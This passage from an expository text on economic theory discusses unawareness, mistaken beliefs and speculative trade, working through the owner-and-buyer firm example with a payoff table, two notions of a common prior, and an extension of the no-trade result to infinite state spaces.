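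Suppose there are two equally likely states. Rabies and leptospirosis exist in both, and a third disease exists only in state 2. Pat has heard of rabies and leptospirosis and is always certain that there is a third disease. Ruth has heard only of rabies. She knows that there is at least one other disease, but she can't tell whether there are one or two. Both are therefore in paranoia. Ruth is never mistaken, and Pat's only mistake is to believe in the third disease in state 1.

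Suppose Pat pays Ruth $2 if there are only two diseases, and Ruth pays Pat $1 if there are three. Ruth expects to win 50 cents on average, and Pat expects to win $1. Both want the bet in both states, so it is common belief that both are willing to bet.

This example satisfies every condition in the list above, so the corollary is wrong about paranoia unless the undefined word "regular" excludes such cases. In state 1, Pat's mistake leads to state 2, as it did when she bet against Dan. But in state 2, Ruth's uncertainty leads back to state 1, although she has made no mistake. The proof doesn't account for this return to state 1 because it covers only steps that come from mistakes.

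We can repair the result by requiring that, if someone is right that she is missing something, every state she considers possible contains the same real items. Mistakes then always lead to states with more real items, nothing leads back, and the states with the most items form a core. Ruth violates this condition because she is unsure whether the third disease exists.

### The owner and the buyer of a firm

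In Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's model, people who are unaware of something have no beliefs about it, so they can't be in denial or paranoid about it. Their 2003 paper, *Interactive Unawareness and Speculative Trade*, gives the example of a firm worth 100 talers. Its owner knows that a lawsuit might reduce its value by 10 talers, and a potential buyer knows that an innovation might increase its value by 10 talers. The owner is unaware of the possible innovation, and the buyer is unaware of the possible lawsuit. Each also knows that the other is unaware of the possibility they themselves have in mind.

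The example works without probabilities, but suppose the lawsuit and the innovation each have a 50% chance of happening. The owner then values the firm at 95 talers and thinks the buyer values it at 100. The buyer values it at 105 and thinks the owner values it at 100. The table shows what the owner and the buyer each expect at three prices, in talers.

| Price | Owner's own gain | Buyer's gain, according to the owner | Buyer's own gain | Owner's gain, according to the buyer |
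|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 4 | 1 | 6 | −1 |
| 100 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 101 | 6 | −1 | 4 | 1 |

At a price of 100, both strictly want to trade, and each thinks the other is indifferent but willing, so their willingness is common knowledge. This can't happen in a standard model without false beliefs, because the true state is always among those each person considers possible. If both were known to be willing at 100 in such a model, the firm would have to be worth exactly 100 in every relevant state, and neither could strictly want to trade. Here, the states the owner considers possible leave out the innovation, so the true state isn't among them. Unlike Dan, he has no false belief about what he is missing.

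One unforeseen possibility on each side is enough for this trade. But Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2013), in *Unawareness, beliefs, and speculative trade*, prove that with a common prior, there can't be common certainty (common knowledge with probability-one belief in place of knowledge) that both sides *strictly* prefer to trade. Here, at any price other than 100, one side thinks the other would refuse.

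Meier and Schipper (2014) conclude in *Speculative Trade under Unawareness* that even tiny transaction costs rule out this kind of speculation. If each side paid a fee of 0.01 talers, the owner would think the buyer was no longer willing to trade, and the buyer would think the same of the owner. The fee thus removes their common certainty that both are willing, but each would still expect to gain 4.99 talers and would say yes if a broker asked them separately.

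A suspicious owner might refuse even without a fee. Meier and Schipper report that Grant and Quiggin apply their argument about past surprises to this example and suggest that caution could make the owner and the buyer reluctant to trade. If the owner believed that the buyer had some unknown good news worth 5 talers on average, he would value the firm at 100 and expect no gain from selling at that price.

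### Two meanings of a common prior

The two no-trade results are hard to compare directly because they use different notions of a common prior. Board and Chung assign one set of probabilities to all the states. Each person's beliefs must then follow from these probabilities, conditional on the states she considers possible, even if the true state isn't one of them. Dan always considers only state 1 possible, so his certainty is consistent with even odds, as is Pat's certainty of state 2.

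Meier and Schipper use a set of probability distributions as the prior, one for each vocabulary in which a person might describe the world. The distributions for poorer and richer vocabularies must agree about everything that both can describe. Each distribution must also be an average of the person's beliefs in different states, weighted by the prior itself. For any event, this average includes only the states in which she is aware of the event.

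Dan and Pat fail this averaging test. Dan is certain of state 1 in every state, so any average of his beliefs gives state 1 a probability of one, while any average of Pat's beliefs gives it a probability of zero. Ruth and Pat don't have a common prior in this sense either, because Ruth always gives each state a probability of one half. So these bets are counterexamples to a no-trade result only under Board and Chung's weaker notion of a common prior.

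*Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024) shows that, in standard models, either people have a common prior or there is a trade they can agree on. The paper distinguishes several kinds of prior and of trade and proves a version of this result for each. The connection is weaker with unawareness, since Heifetz and colleagues found an example in which people have no common prior but still can't make a speculative trade.

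### Infinitely many possibilities

The 2013 theorem covers only finite sets of states. Meier and Schipper extend it to infinite sets, partly because people are more likely to be unaware of something when there are very many possibilities. They show that two people can't have common certainty that one of them expects the firm to be worth at most 99 talers and the other at least 101. The same is true of any other two different amounts.

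They assume a common prior that gives positive probability to every belief a person might have. They also make technical assumptions about the sets of states and require the firm's value to vary continuously across states. Continuity still allows sudden jumps. For example, the value of a government bond could depend on whether the eurozone stays together, as long as the model puts the two outcomes in separate parts of the set of states.

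The most important assumption is that vocabularies can't keep getting poorer forever. Without it, the owner might think that the buyer is less aware than he is, and that she thinks he is less aware still, and so on without end. The proof needs the assumption because it has to find a poorest vocabulary in which the supposed common certainty still holds. In the argument about denial, each mistake led to a state with fewer real items, and the chain of mistakes had to end because the number of states was finite. A person can still be unaware of infinitely many things, as long as any such chain of beliefs about each other's awareness eventually stops.
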